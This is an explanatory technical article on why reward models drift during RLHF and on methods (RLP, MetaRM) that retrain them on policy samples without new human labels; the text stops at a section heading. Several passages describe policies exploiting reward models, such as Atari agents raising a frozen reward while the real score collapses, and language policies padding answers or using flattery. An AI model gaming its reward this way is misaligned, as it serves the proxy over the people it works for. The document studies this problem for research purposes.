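# Updating reward models on a policy's own outputs without new human labels

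## Why a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy trains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF fits a second neural network, the reward model, to a set of these comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. During this training, the language model is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and an answer drawn from those probabilities is called a policy sample.

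The reward model learns from human comparisons of answers written by an early version of the language model. It then scores answers from later versions, which differ more and more from the early ones, partly because the language model is trained on those scores. Eventually the scores stop matching human judgments. The usual fix is to collect new human comparisons, which costs money and slows training, so researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model on newer answers that no person has judged.

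### The three steps

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the language model trains to imitate them. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting SFT model, which usually also generates the answers that people later compare.

Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to a prompt *x*, and a person marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. Together they make a preference pair. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, the score *r(x, y)* of answer *y*. To train it, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. Most take the one that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, still the common choice according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With *y⁺*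 for the preferred answer and *y⁻* for the rejected one, it reads:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. For one pair the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of the human's choice is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If the preferred answer scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be 0.05.

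The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so the network is extrapolating when it scores an answer unlike any that people compared.

In the last step the policy trains to raise the score, minus a charge for moving away from the SFT model:

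$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a constant β sets its weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of the method to text at OpenAI. It used the plain pretrained model as the reference, with β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points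 of reward.

The penalty is meant partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, but it does this only loosely. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the reward model overrates an answer by half a point, then at β = 0.1 that answer's probability relative to other answers ends up about 150 times too high. Small errors in the reward model therefore become large errors in the policy if training runs long enough for the policy to exploit them.

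### The Atari agents

Researchers saw this problem in video games before they saw it in chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, illustrated it with agents that had learned to play Atari games from preferences. The experiment is from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The agents could not see the game's score. An annotator compared clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that judged clips by the true game score. The comparisons arrived throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from what the agent was currently doing.

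"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) took the reward model from the best run on each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models had trained alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the frozen model's reward rose steeply while the real score collapsed. The agents had found reward exploits, which are behaviours that the reward model scores high and the true reward scores low.

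The reward model becomes unreliable because of distribution shift, meaning that it now scores inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Leike and colleagues pointed out that a machine-learning model's predictions are usually meaningful only on inputs like its training data, and they knew of no principled solution. Continued human feedback worked in Atari games, where Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only after feedback had stopped. An annotator who is still labeling can mark an exploit down as soon as the agent starts using it regularly. Even with ongoing feedback, they saw temporary dips in the real score, especially when the labels were noisy.

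In language tasks, length is a familiar loophole. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a set of comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding words well past the point where they help. They had seen OpenAI's policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

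### A stand-in for people

Tracking the decline of a policy's true quality with human judges takes a great many labels, at many points in many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold model scored the policies' answers during training, but those scores were not used to train the policies. The difference in size is deliberate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that it imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

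The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. This is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that for reinforcement learning a simple curve fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})}$$

Here *d* is the distance the policy has travelled from its starting point, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve is unrealistic very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Further out, the gold score peaks and then falls, and at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance the policy is back to the quality it started with. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, which puts the peak further out. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance.

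Random error alone does not cause this fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, some of the optimization would be wasted on noise, but the gold score would still rise whenever the small model's score rose. Gao and colleagues expect distribution shift to be the main reason the gold score falls. In their setup, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

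Experiments with a gold reward can measure both the policy and the reward model. The gold score is the average gold reward of the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's score to zero and scaled the scores to unit variance, so their figures are in standard deviations. Gold agreement is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the gold reward, with 50% expected from random guessing. It depends on whose answers make up the pairs. For example, a reward model could agree with the gold reward on 75% of pairs from the SFT model but only 60% of pairs from the current policy. High agreement does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy can exploit even one kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

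Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer, often the SFT model's. It doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. A policy that beats the reference by 0.1 points on nine prompts in ten and loses by 5 points on the tenth has a 90% win rate, but its average gold score is 0.41 below the reference's. Some researchers instead average the judge's preference probability over the prompts, which would give the same policy 47% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

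All of these treat the gold model as the truth. Whatever people get wrong when they label stays outside the experiment.

### Asking people again

The direct remedy for distribution shift is to have people compare fresh samples from the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues built this into their training runs. Their labellers picked the best of four answers, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two answers to four. A run lasted 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer, and a formula fixed how many labels had to be in before episode *n*:

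$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

*N₀* is the number of labels before reinforcement learning starts, and *N* is the final total. Three quarters of the additional labels are due by halfway through the run. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The reward model was trained once before the first episode and 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model with a new output layer and making a single pass through all the labels so far.

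On summarization, collecting fresh labels during training worked better than spending the whole labeling budget on the original model's answers. With 60,000 labels each, judges preferred the summaries from the run with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match its results table.) The policy trained with labels on only the original model's answers often wrote inaccurate summaries. These are single runs, however, and the paper notes that results vary considerably from run to run. It also acknowledges that the gap in ROUGE, an automatic score of overlap with a reference summary, may be largely noise.

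On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, fresh labels made little or no difference. With 5,000 labels for each collection method, judges split 50 to 50 on cheerfulness and 52 to 48 in favor of fresh labels on description. The paper suggests that this is because learning style takes so little data, since 5,000 labels did as well as 20,000. Presumably a reward model that has learned to recognize cheerful prose can still do so after the policy changes, whereas the kinds of errors in a summary change with the model that writes it.

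Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the policy trained, so a bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped everything, and bad labels often came to light only after the run had ended. They concluded that labels should be collected in large batches, with each round training the policy against a frozen reward model, collecting comparisons of its answers, and refitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues later estimated, but did not test, the benefit of such rounds. If their curve holds in every round, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *b·d·*log *k* to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

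Developers who want a current reward model still usually get new labels from people or simulations of people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several labeling schedules at Google DeepMind, using a policy with 9 billion parameters. Updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons did much better than collecting all the comparisons first. The best version drew sixteen answers to each prompt and requested a comparison of the pair on which a hundred small reward networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional run that used 200,000. The labels came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this is also a gold-reward experiment, and the paper's headline thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation. Fresh labels alone were not enough. Earlier algorithms of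 this type collapsed after some number of batches, and the team had to add a small positive constant to every training signal to prevent this.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a method that needs no new human comparisons. Moonshot first trains the model on preference data, then has it judge its own answers to open-ended prompts. During reinforcement learning, this judge keeps learning from the current policy's attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the new information comes from those checks. The design assumes that a judge that improves on mathematics also becomes better at judging tasks such as creative writing.

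A policy sample consists of a prompt and an answer. The developer can add the probability that the policy gave the answer and the score that the reward model gave it, but none of these is a judgement of quality. When a method updates a reward model on such samples without new human labels, new information about quality may come from an answer checker or from another AI model that acts as judge and learned its preferences elsewhere. If the method has no such source, any improvement in the reward model must come from the old human labels or from an assumption about which samples are bad.

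## Reward Learning on Policy: retraining on ten answers per prompt

In March 2024, Lang, Huang and Li of Alibaba published *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, which introduced Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), a way to retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers without new human comparisons. Its two variants replace the missing comparisons with different assumptions. RLP-UML assumes that two answers to the same prompt share whatever matters for judging them, and RLP-SPG assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is better than the ones it gives rarely. Both variants beat ordinary RLHF by small margins in the original experiments. A year later, a second group re-implemented RLP-SPG and found it worse than ordinary RLHF in three of four settings.

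### The procedure

RLP takes five steps. The first three are ordinary RLHF, in which Lang and colleagues train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. In step four, they sample ten answers per prompt from the trained policy for a set of prompts, then train a new reward model on the original human comparisons and these samples. In step five, they train a new policy against the new reward model, starting again from the SFT model.

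The first policy serves only as a source of samples. The second policy starts again from the SFT model, so it doesn't inherit the first policy's flaws through its weights, and they return only if the new reward model also scores them highly. However, the samples come from the region the first policy moved into, and the second policy may move somewhere else. A developer could repeat steps four and five to follow it, though Lang and colleagues ran them only once.

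Every policy and reward model used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a testbed for this kind of research. It supplies 10,000 prompts with written answers for fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts for preference pairs, and 20,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Ten samples for each unlabeled prompt would make 200,000 answers.

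AlpacaFarm's main feature is a set of 13 simulated annotators, OpenAI models queried with different instructions and examples. They agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. Dubois and colleagues randomly flip a quarter of the simulated preferences used for training to imitate human inconsistency, but none of those used to judge finished policies.

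The testbed also showed the distribution shift that RLP is meant to address. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 637 after PPO. (Dubois and colleagues report the second figure in tokens, but they capped answers at 300 tokens, so it must be in characters.) The first reward model learned from the short answers and then had to score the long ones.

### RLP-UML: two answers as two views

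Unsupervised multi-view learning (UML) leaves the human comparisons unchanged and adds a second training goal that uses the policy samples. This goal concerns the reward model's representation of an answer, which is the list of numbers the network computes from the text before turning them into a score.

It is based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label and drops the rest, so irrelevant changes in the input can't distort the prediction. A developer who has labels can train for this directly, but without them it isn't clear which information is irrelevant.

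Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, get around this by using two views of the same thing. Take two photographs of one object from different angles. The object is recognizable in both, so anything that appears in only one photograph, such as the angle or the lighting, can't be needed to name it. The network can safely discard whatever the two views don't share. This works under a condition that they call mutual redundancy:

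$$I(\ell;\, v_1 \mid v_2) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(\ell;\, v_2 \mid v_1) = 0$$

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are the views and *ℓ* is the label. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that once you have seen one view, the other gives no further information about the label.

In RLP-UML a view is the prompt plus one of the policy's answers to it. Two small networks on top of the reward model's last layer turn each view into a Gaussian distribution, one giving the centre and the other the spread. A draw from that distribution is the representation *z*. The loss on the policy samples is

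$$L_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big)$$

The first term encourages representations that carry information about each other. This mutual information can't be computed exactly, so the method estimates it with another network that learns to tell matched pairs (two answers to the same prompt) from mismatched ones. The estimate is higher when the two kinds of pair are easier to tell apart.

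The second term is the symmetrized KL divergence, which averages the KL divergences between the two distributions in each direction. It penalizes any difference between the two representations. If both distributions have a spread of 1, the penalty is 0.5 when their centres lie 1 apart in a single coordinate and 2 when they lie 2 apart.

The reward model then trains on the sum

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + 0.5\, L_M$$

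where *L*<sub>BT</sub> is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons.

A reward model doesn't meet the redundancy condition. Two photographs of the same object share its label, but a reward model has to predict how good one particular answer is, and a second answer to the same prompt doesn't reveal whether the first contains a mistake. When Federici and colleagues make artificial views of a single image, they use changes that preserve the label, such as shifting the picture slightly. The equivalent for a reward model would be rewording an answer without changing its quality, whereas a fresh sample from the policy can be much better or much worse.

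It is possible to work out exactly what the two views share. Both contain the prompt *x* word for word, and once the prompt is fixed, the policy draws the two answers independently. So

$$I(v_1; v_2) = H(x) + I(y_1; y_2 \mid x) = H(x)$$

where *H(x)*, the entropy of the prompt, is the amount of information needed to specify it. The two views have nothing in common except the prompt. A network could therefore minimize *L_M* by encoding the prompt and ignoring the answer. The two representations would be identical, the KL term would be zero, and the mutual information would be as high as it can go.

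That representation could not rank answers, because a score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers in a pair. The score cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving every pair with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

In practice the reward model shouldn't get that far, because the human comparisons train it to tell two answers apart. It also has some leeway, because the small networks that produce *z* can drop the details of an answer while the layer below them, which also feeds the score, keeps them. The loss could still help by adapting the reward model's layers to text from the current policy. Lang and colleagues trained policies against the reward model and compared win rates, but didn't test the reward model itself for this effect.

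### RLP-SPG: labels from the largest cluster

The synthetic preference generation (SPG) variant drops the loss on representations and supplements the human preference pairs with machine-made ones, which come from a vote among the ten answers.

Ten answers rarely match word for word, so the vote has to group them by meaning. Lang and colleagues do this with a procedure from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A network trained to recognize entailment checks whether one answer must be true if the other is, and two answers count as equivalent only if this holds in both directions. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the algorithm compares each new answer with the existing clusters and starts a new cluster if none matches. The share of answers in the largest cluster is the confidence score, and Lang and colleagues drop every prompt where it is below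 one half.

One of the paper's prompts asks for a scientific explanation of why the sky is blue, and its largest cluster held six of the ten answers. The paper doesn't list the answers, but suppose six say air scatters blue light more than red, three say the sky reflects the sea, and one says the ozone layer is the cause. The clusters then have 6, 3 and 1 members, and the largest share is 0.6, so the prompt stays in.

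The preferred answer is the one in the cluster of six that the old reward model scores highest. The rejected answer is a random draw from the other four, so it has a 75% chance of mentioning the sea and a 25% chance of mentioning ozone. The new reward model trains on this pair exactly as it trains on a human comparison.

If the clusters had held 4, 3 and 3 answers, the largest share would be 0.4 and the prompt would be excluded. If all ten answers had been in one cluster, there would be no answer to reject, and so no pair.

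The label is right when most of the policy's answers are right. If six of the ten had named the sea as the cause, the same procedure would have trained the reward model to prefer that explanation. Majority voting has worked well on problems with a single correct result, such as arithmetic, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Lang and colleagues apply the same assumption to general instructions, where many different answers can be good.

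The clustering also adds errors. Under the strict test, a "neutral" verdict in either direction separates two answers, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which the test fails to match two correct descriptions of mammals because one adds the words "like humans and dogs". In RLP-SPG, the fuller description could end up alone in a cluster, and the random draw could then pick it as the rejected answer.

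### Win rates and sampling error

The results are win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The simulated annotators supplied the training preferences and judged the results in the simulated columns, while people did both in the human column.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated | AlpacaFarm, human | LLMBar, simulated | Vicuna, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.7 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
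| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| RLP-UML | 49.1 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

Both variants beat PPO in every column, and RLP-SPG beats RLP-UML in every column. The gaps are small, though, and the table in the paper has no error bars. AlpacaFarm's test has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

which is 1.8 percentage points at 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues print the same figure next to their own PPO result. The difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the two are independent. RLP-SPG's lead of 3.4 points over PPO is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 8.3. RLP-UML's lead of 2.3 points is 0.9 standard errors. Among human judges the leads are 2.3 points for RLP-SPG and 1.4 for RLP-UML, both under one standard error.

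The true error could be smaller than this because both policies answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for any policy to win, and pairing the results by prompt would cancel that out, but the paper doesn't give per-prompt results. Other sources of error make it larger. The calculation ignores the variation between training runs with identical settings. Lang and colleagues also took the PPO figures for AlpacaFarm from Dubois and colleagues instead of rerunning PPO alongside their own method, so the human-judged gap compares two separate rounds of annotation.

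The other two benchmarks add little evidence. LLMBar has 100 prompts, so the standard error of a difference is about 7 points. Vicuna has 80, so RLP-SPG's 5-point lead amounts to four prompts. Vicuna is also probably not a separate test, because AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts include 80 from the Vicuna test set. The human-judged result is better evidence because it comes from separate training on different preference data and points in the same direction.

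Lang and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck loss mattered by replacing it with three alternatives in RLP-UML. A loss that maximizes the information between an answer and its own representation gave 44.4% on AlpacaFarm, below PPO. A loss that keeps only the mutual-information term between the two views gave 48.1%, and a contrastive loss, which pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, gave 48.2%. The full bottleneck loss gave 49.1%.

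They take this as evidence that removing superficial information helps. The direct comparison is with the loss without the KL term, which scores one point lower than the full loss, or about eight of 805 prompts. On LLMBar it also scores one point lower, which is a single prompt.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels were

Lang and colleagues also checked the machine-made labels directly, using the AlpacaFarm annotator as the gold reward. They compared four ways of labelling policy samples and trained a policy with each.

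| Source of the label | Agreement with the annotator | Win rate on AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback on two answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| Old reward model's ranking of two answers | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest of the clusters, every prompt kept | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest of the clusters, share of at least half (RLP-SPG) | 59% | 50.2% |

Even the best of these labels is wrong about four times in ten. This rate is hard to interpret because Lang and colleagues don't specify whether the annotator's random flips were on when it graded the labels. If a quarter of the gold labels were flipped, an observed agreement of 59% would mean 68% agreement with the unflipped labels, and 56% would mean 62%.

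The 52% for AI feedback is weak evidence about AI feedback in general, because the judge was the policy itself, a model with 7 billion parameters. Dubois and colleagues got 68% agreement with human majorities from their best single GPT-4 prompt.

The results don't support Lang and colleagues' conclusion that sampling ten answers instead of two produces better labels. With every prompt kept, the majority vote agreed with the annotator 55% of the time, against 56% for the old reward model's ranking of two answers, and the win rates were also nearly equal. Agreement rose to 59% only after Lang and colleagues removed prompts with a low majority share. Larger majorities may be more trustworthy, or the remaining prompts may be easier to judge, in which case the old reward model would have done better on them too. Testing the old reward model on only those prompts would settle the question, but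 the paper doesn't do this.

The win rate for the old reward model's ranking is also odd. The policy scored 2.1 points above PPO, even though the reward model was retrained on its own labels, which contain no outside information about quality. Training on a model's own labels can sometimes help, but the gain is also within sampling error.

The 56% figure also measures how unreliable the old reward model had become, since it is that model's gold agreement on pairs from the trained policy. Lang and colleagues don't report the same measurement for the new reward model in either variant, so it is unclear how much agreement the retraining recovered. They claim that RLP keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's answers, but their evidence is the accuracy of the reward model's training labels and the win rate of the resulting policy. They also don't report the old reward model's agreement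 on pairs from the SFT model, so the size of the drop to 56% is unknown.

The win rates also can't show whether overoptimization decreased, because each method has a single win rate and no curve of quality during training. A policy could score higher when it was measured and still collapse just as fast with more training.

### Exploits that may survive

The preferred answers in RLP-SPG's pairs averaged 510 characters, 14% longer than the rejected ones, which averaged 449. Training on these pairs pushes the reward model's scores further in favor of longer answers. This is a concern because policies often exploit reward models by writing longer answers, and Lang and colleagues themselves used the growth in length after PPO as an example of distribution shift. They read the length difference in the pairs as a good sign because, in the example they show, the longer answer is more comprehensive.

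The difference may come from length bias in the old reward model rather than from the clustering. The old reward model picks the preferred answer from the largest cluster, while the rejected answer is drawn at random, so any bias the model has toward length passes into the new labels. The paper doesn't measure the two effects separately.

The evaluation is unlikely to reveal the problem. Dubois and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. A shared preference for length could therefore explain some of the agreement between the pseudo-labels and the simulated annotator, and some of the policy's higher win rate.

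The paper's showcase example is a question about which drawers to have for clothes. The SFT model suggests seven drawers in a single sentence. The RLP-SPG policy lists ten, including one for cleaning supplies "like a laundry bin or ironing board" and one for items such as first-aid kits. Lang and colleagues present this as a clear illustration of why judges preferred RLP, though a reader could just as well take the longer list for padding.

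The filter on cluster size leaves another gap. In the examples Lang and colleagues list, the rejected prompts allow a wider range of answers than the prompts that passed. A request to describe the life and reign of King Charles II had a largest share of 0.1, meaning that no two of the ten answers matched. A question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad scored 0.2, and a request for a five-word sentence about the user's day scored 0.4. The prompts that passed asked for synonyms of "tenacious" (0.7), the main idea of a passage (0.8), and a tweet summarizing an article (0.9).

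Lang and colleagues note that open-ended and creative prompts tend to fail the filter. The Charles II prompt is factual but also fails, so long answers seem to fail too, presumably because two biographies rarely make exactly the same claims. For all these prompts, the new reward model gets no new pairs and relies on the same human comparisons as before. Judges also have no correct answer to check against on these prompts, and length and polish probably influence them most there.

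Even on the prompts that pass, the vote misses some exploits. It groups answers by meaning, so a plain answer and a flattering one fall in the same cluster if they make the same claims. And once a policy has fully adopted a habit, all ten answers have it, so no training pair includes an answer without it.

### The re-implementation

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares RLP-SPG with its own method, which reweights the old human labels toward the current policy. Lang and colleagues' paper gives a web address for its code, but Ackermann and colleagues could find no public implementation and wrote their own from the paper's description.

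The experiments used a gold-reward setup like the one Gao and colleagues introduced. The gold reward model, which is openly available and has 8 billion parameters, labelled 278,496 pairs of answers from the SFT model and later judged each policy's answers against the reference answers in the dataset. The policies were Pythia with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, both much smaller than LLaMA-7B. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and a version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot task, restricted to short prompts and to answers of at most 106 tokens.

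| Task and policy | SFT model | PPO | RLP-SPG | RLP-SPG minus PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | −5.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 72.8 | −7.7 |
| Short chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 | +2.3 |
| Short chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 60.8 | −5.3 |

The first row gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, each with its own SFT model and preference data. The other rows are single runs. RLP-SPG's standard deviation in the first row is almost 10 points, so its mean has a standard error of about 5.6, and the gap to PPO is about one standard error. No single row proves that RLP-SPG is worse, but it does worse in three of the four, by more than the gains that Lang and colleagues reported.

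The 3.4-point lead in the original results appears to come from a single training run, so it means little if another seed could move the result by 10 points. The spread between seeds might be smaller for a larger model, but Lang and colleagues didn't measure it.

The comparison was not perfectly even. On the summarization task, PPO trained on 300,000 samples and RLP-SPG on 200,000, though this probably explains little of the difference in results, since PPO had stopped improving well before the end of its run. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, but Ackermann and colleagues did make some effort to tune RLP-SPG. They lowered the cluster threshold from five answers out of ten to four and switched to a larger entailment model, because each change worked slightly better. The lower threshold keeps more prompts, including some where six of the ten answers disagree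 with the one marked as preferred. It also allows two clusters of four to tie, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

In another experiment in the same paper, Ackermann and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 256 chatbot prompts from the PPO-trained Qwen policy and clustered them by two-way entailment, which gave 11.9 clusters per prompt on average. Since every cluster contains at least one answer, the largest held at most 9.1 of the 20 answers on average, or about 45%. Under the original threshold of one half, many of these prompts would have no majority and so produce no pair, even though the answers were short.

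Neither group tested why the results differ, but the setups suggest some explanations. Lang and colleagues had 10,000 preference pairs, and in the simulated experiments a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Their first reward model was weak, so extra pairs with 59% accuracy may have improved it. Ackermann and colleagues had almost 28 times as many pairs, with no random flips. Their first reward model was presumably much better, so pseudo-labels that are often wrong would be more likely to make it worse. The cap on answer length may also have mattered. If some of RLP-SPG's original advantage came from writing longer answers, a limit of 106 tokens would have removed most of that gain.

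## MetaRM and DIAL: two opposite uses of unlabeled policy samples

RLP-SPG turns policy samples into preference pairs, and many of its labels are wrong. A developer can avoid wrong labels by leaving the samples unlabeled and using them only to change how the reward model treats new text. MetaRM (January 2024) trains the reward model so that its scores for several answers to one prompt differ more. DIAL (January 2025) trains it to represent policy samples internally in much the same way as the answers people judged. Policies trained with either method beat ordinary PPO in the original experiments. But neither team measured gold agreement on policy samples, and each left out a control run that would show where the gain came from.

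### Score differences that shrink

A group at Fudan University introduced MetaRM in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and described it more fully in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The papers share many authors and report the same main results, so the later one isn't an independent test.

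During PPO, Dou and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between their reward model scores. The variance of these differences fell as training went on, and after PPO most pairs had nearly equal scores. The team concluded that the reward model had lost its ability to tell answers apart, which motivated MetaRM.

Another possible explanation is that the answers themselves had become more alike. The same paper measures repetitiveness with an index that combines overlap in wording and in meaning. On helpfulness prompts, the index rose from 0.04 for the SFT model to 0.29 after PPO. It covers the whole test set, so it doesn't directly measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, but those answers probably became more alike too. Even a perfect judge would give more similar answers closer scores.

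### The MetaRM update

Each training step uses a batch of human preference pairs and a batch of prompts with *k* policy samples each, *s₁* to *s_k*. The experiments used five samples per prompt. The difference loss measures how far apart the reward model scores them:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r_i* is the score of sample *s_i*, the sum counts each pair of samples once, and *θ* stands for the reward model's parameters. For two equal scores σ is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as they move apart, so with five samples *J* runs from 0.4 to just under 0.8. Despite its name, the training tries to raise this loss. It does so in two steps, where *L* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the human pairs:

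$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla L(\theta')$$

The first step moves the parameters from *θ* to *θ′*, in the direction that spreads the scores. The second computes the gradient of the preference loss on the human pairs at *θ′* but applies it to *θ*. Training then discards *θ′*, so the reward model keeps only the update from the human pairs, computed as if it had already taken the spreading step. This technique comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to do well after a further adjustment.

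Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer in a human-labeled pair 0.8 points above the rejected one. The pair's weight in the parameter update is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, here 0.31. If the spreading step would widen the gap to 1.2 points, that probability falls to 0.23, and if it would narrow the gap to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.40. The update therefore shifts weight toward the human pairs that conflict with spreading.

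Wang and colleagues describe the opposite effect. They approximate the loss at the moved parameters as

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \nabla J(\theta)$$

and argue that the dot product is large when lowering *L* and raising *J* require similar changes, so the reward model learns more from pairs that help it distinguish new answers. But lowering *L* means moving against its gradient, so the dot product is negative when the two aims agree. Correcting the sign makes the method look more cautious than its description. It favors parameters at which learning the human preferences also spreads the scores on new answers, and it puts extra weight on preferences that spreading would damage. This fits the finding that MetaRM left accuracy on held-out human pairs unchanged.

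### Results over several rounds

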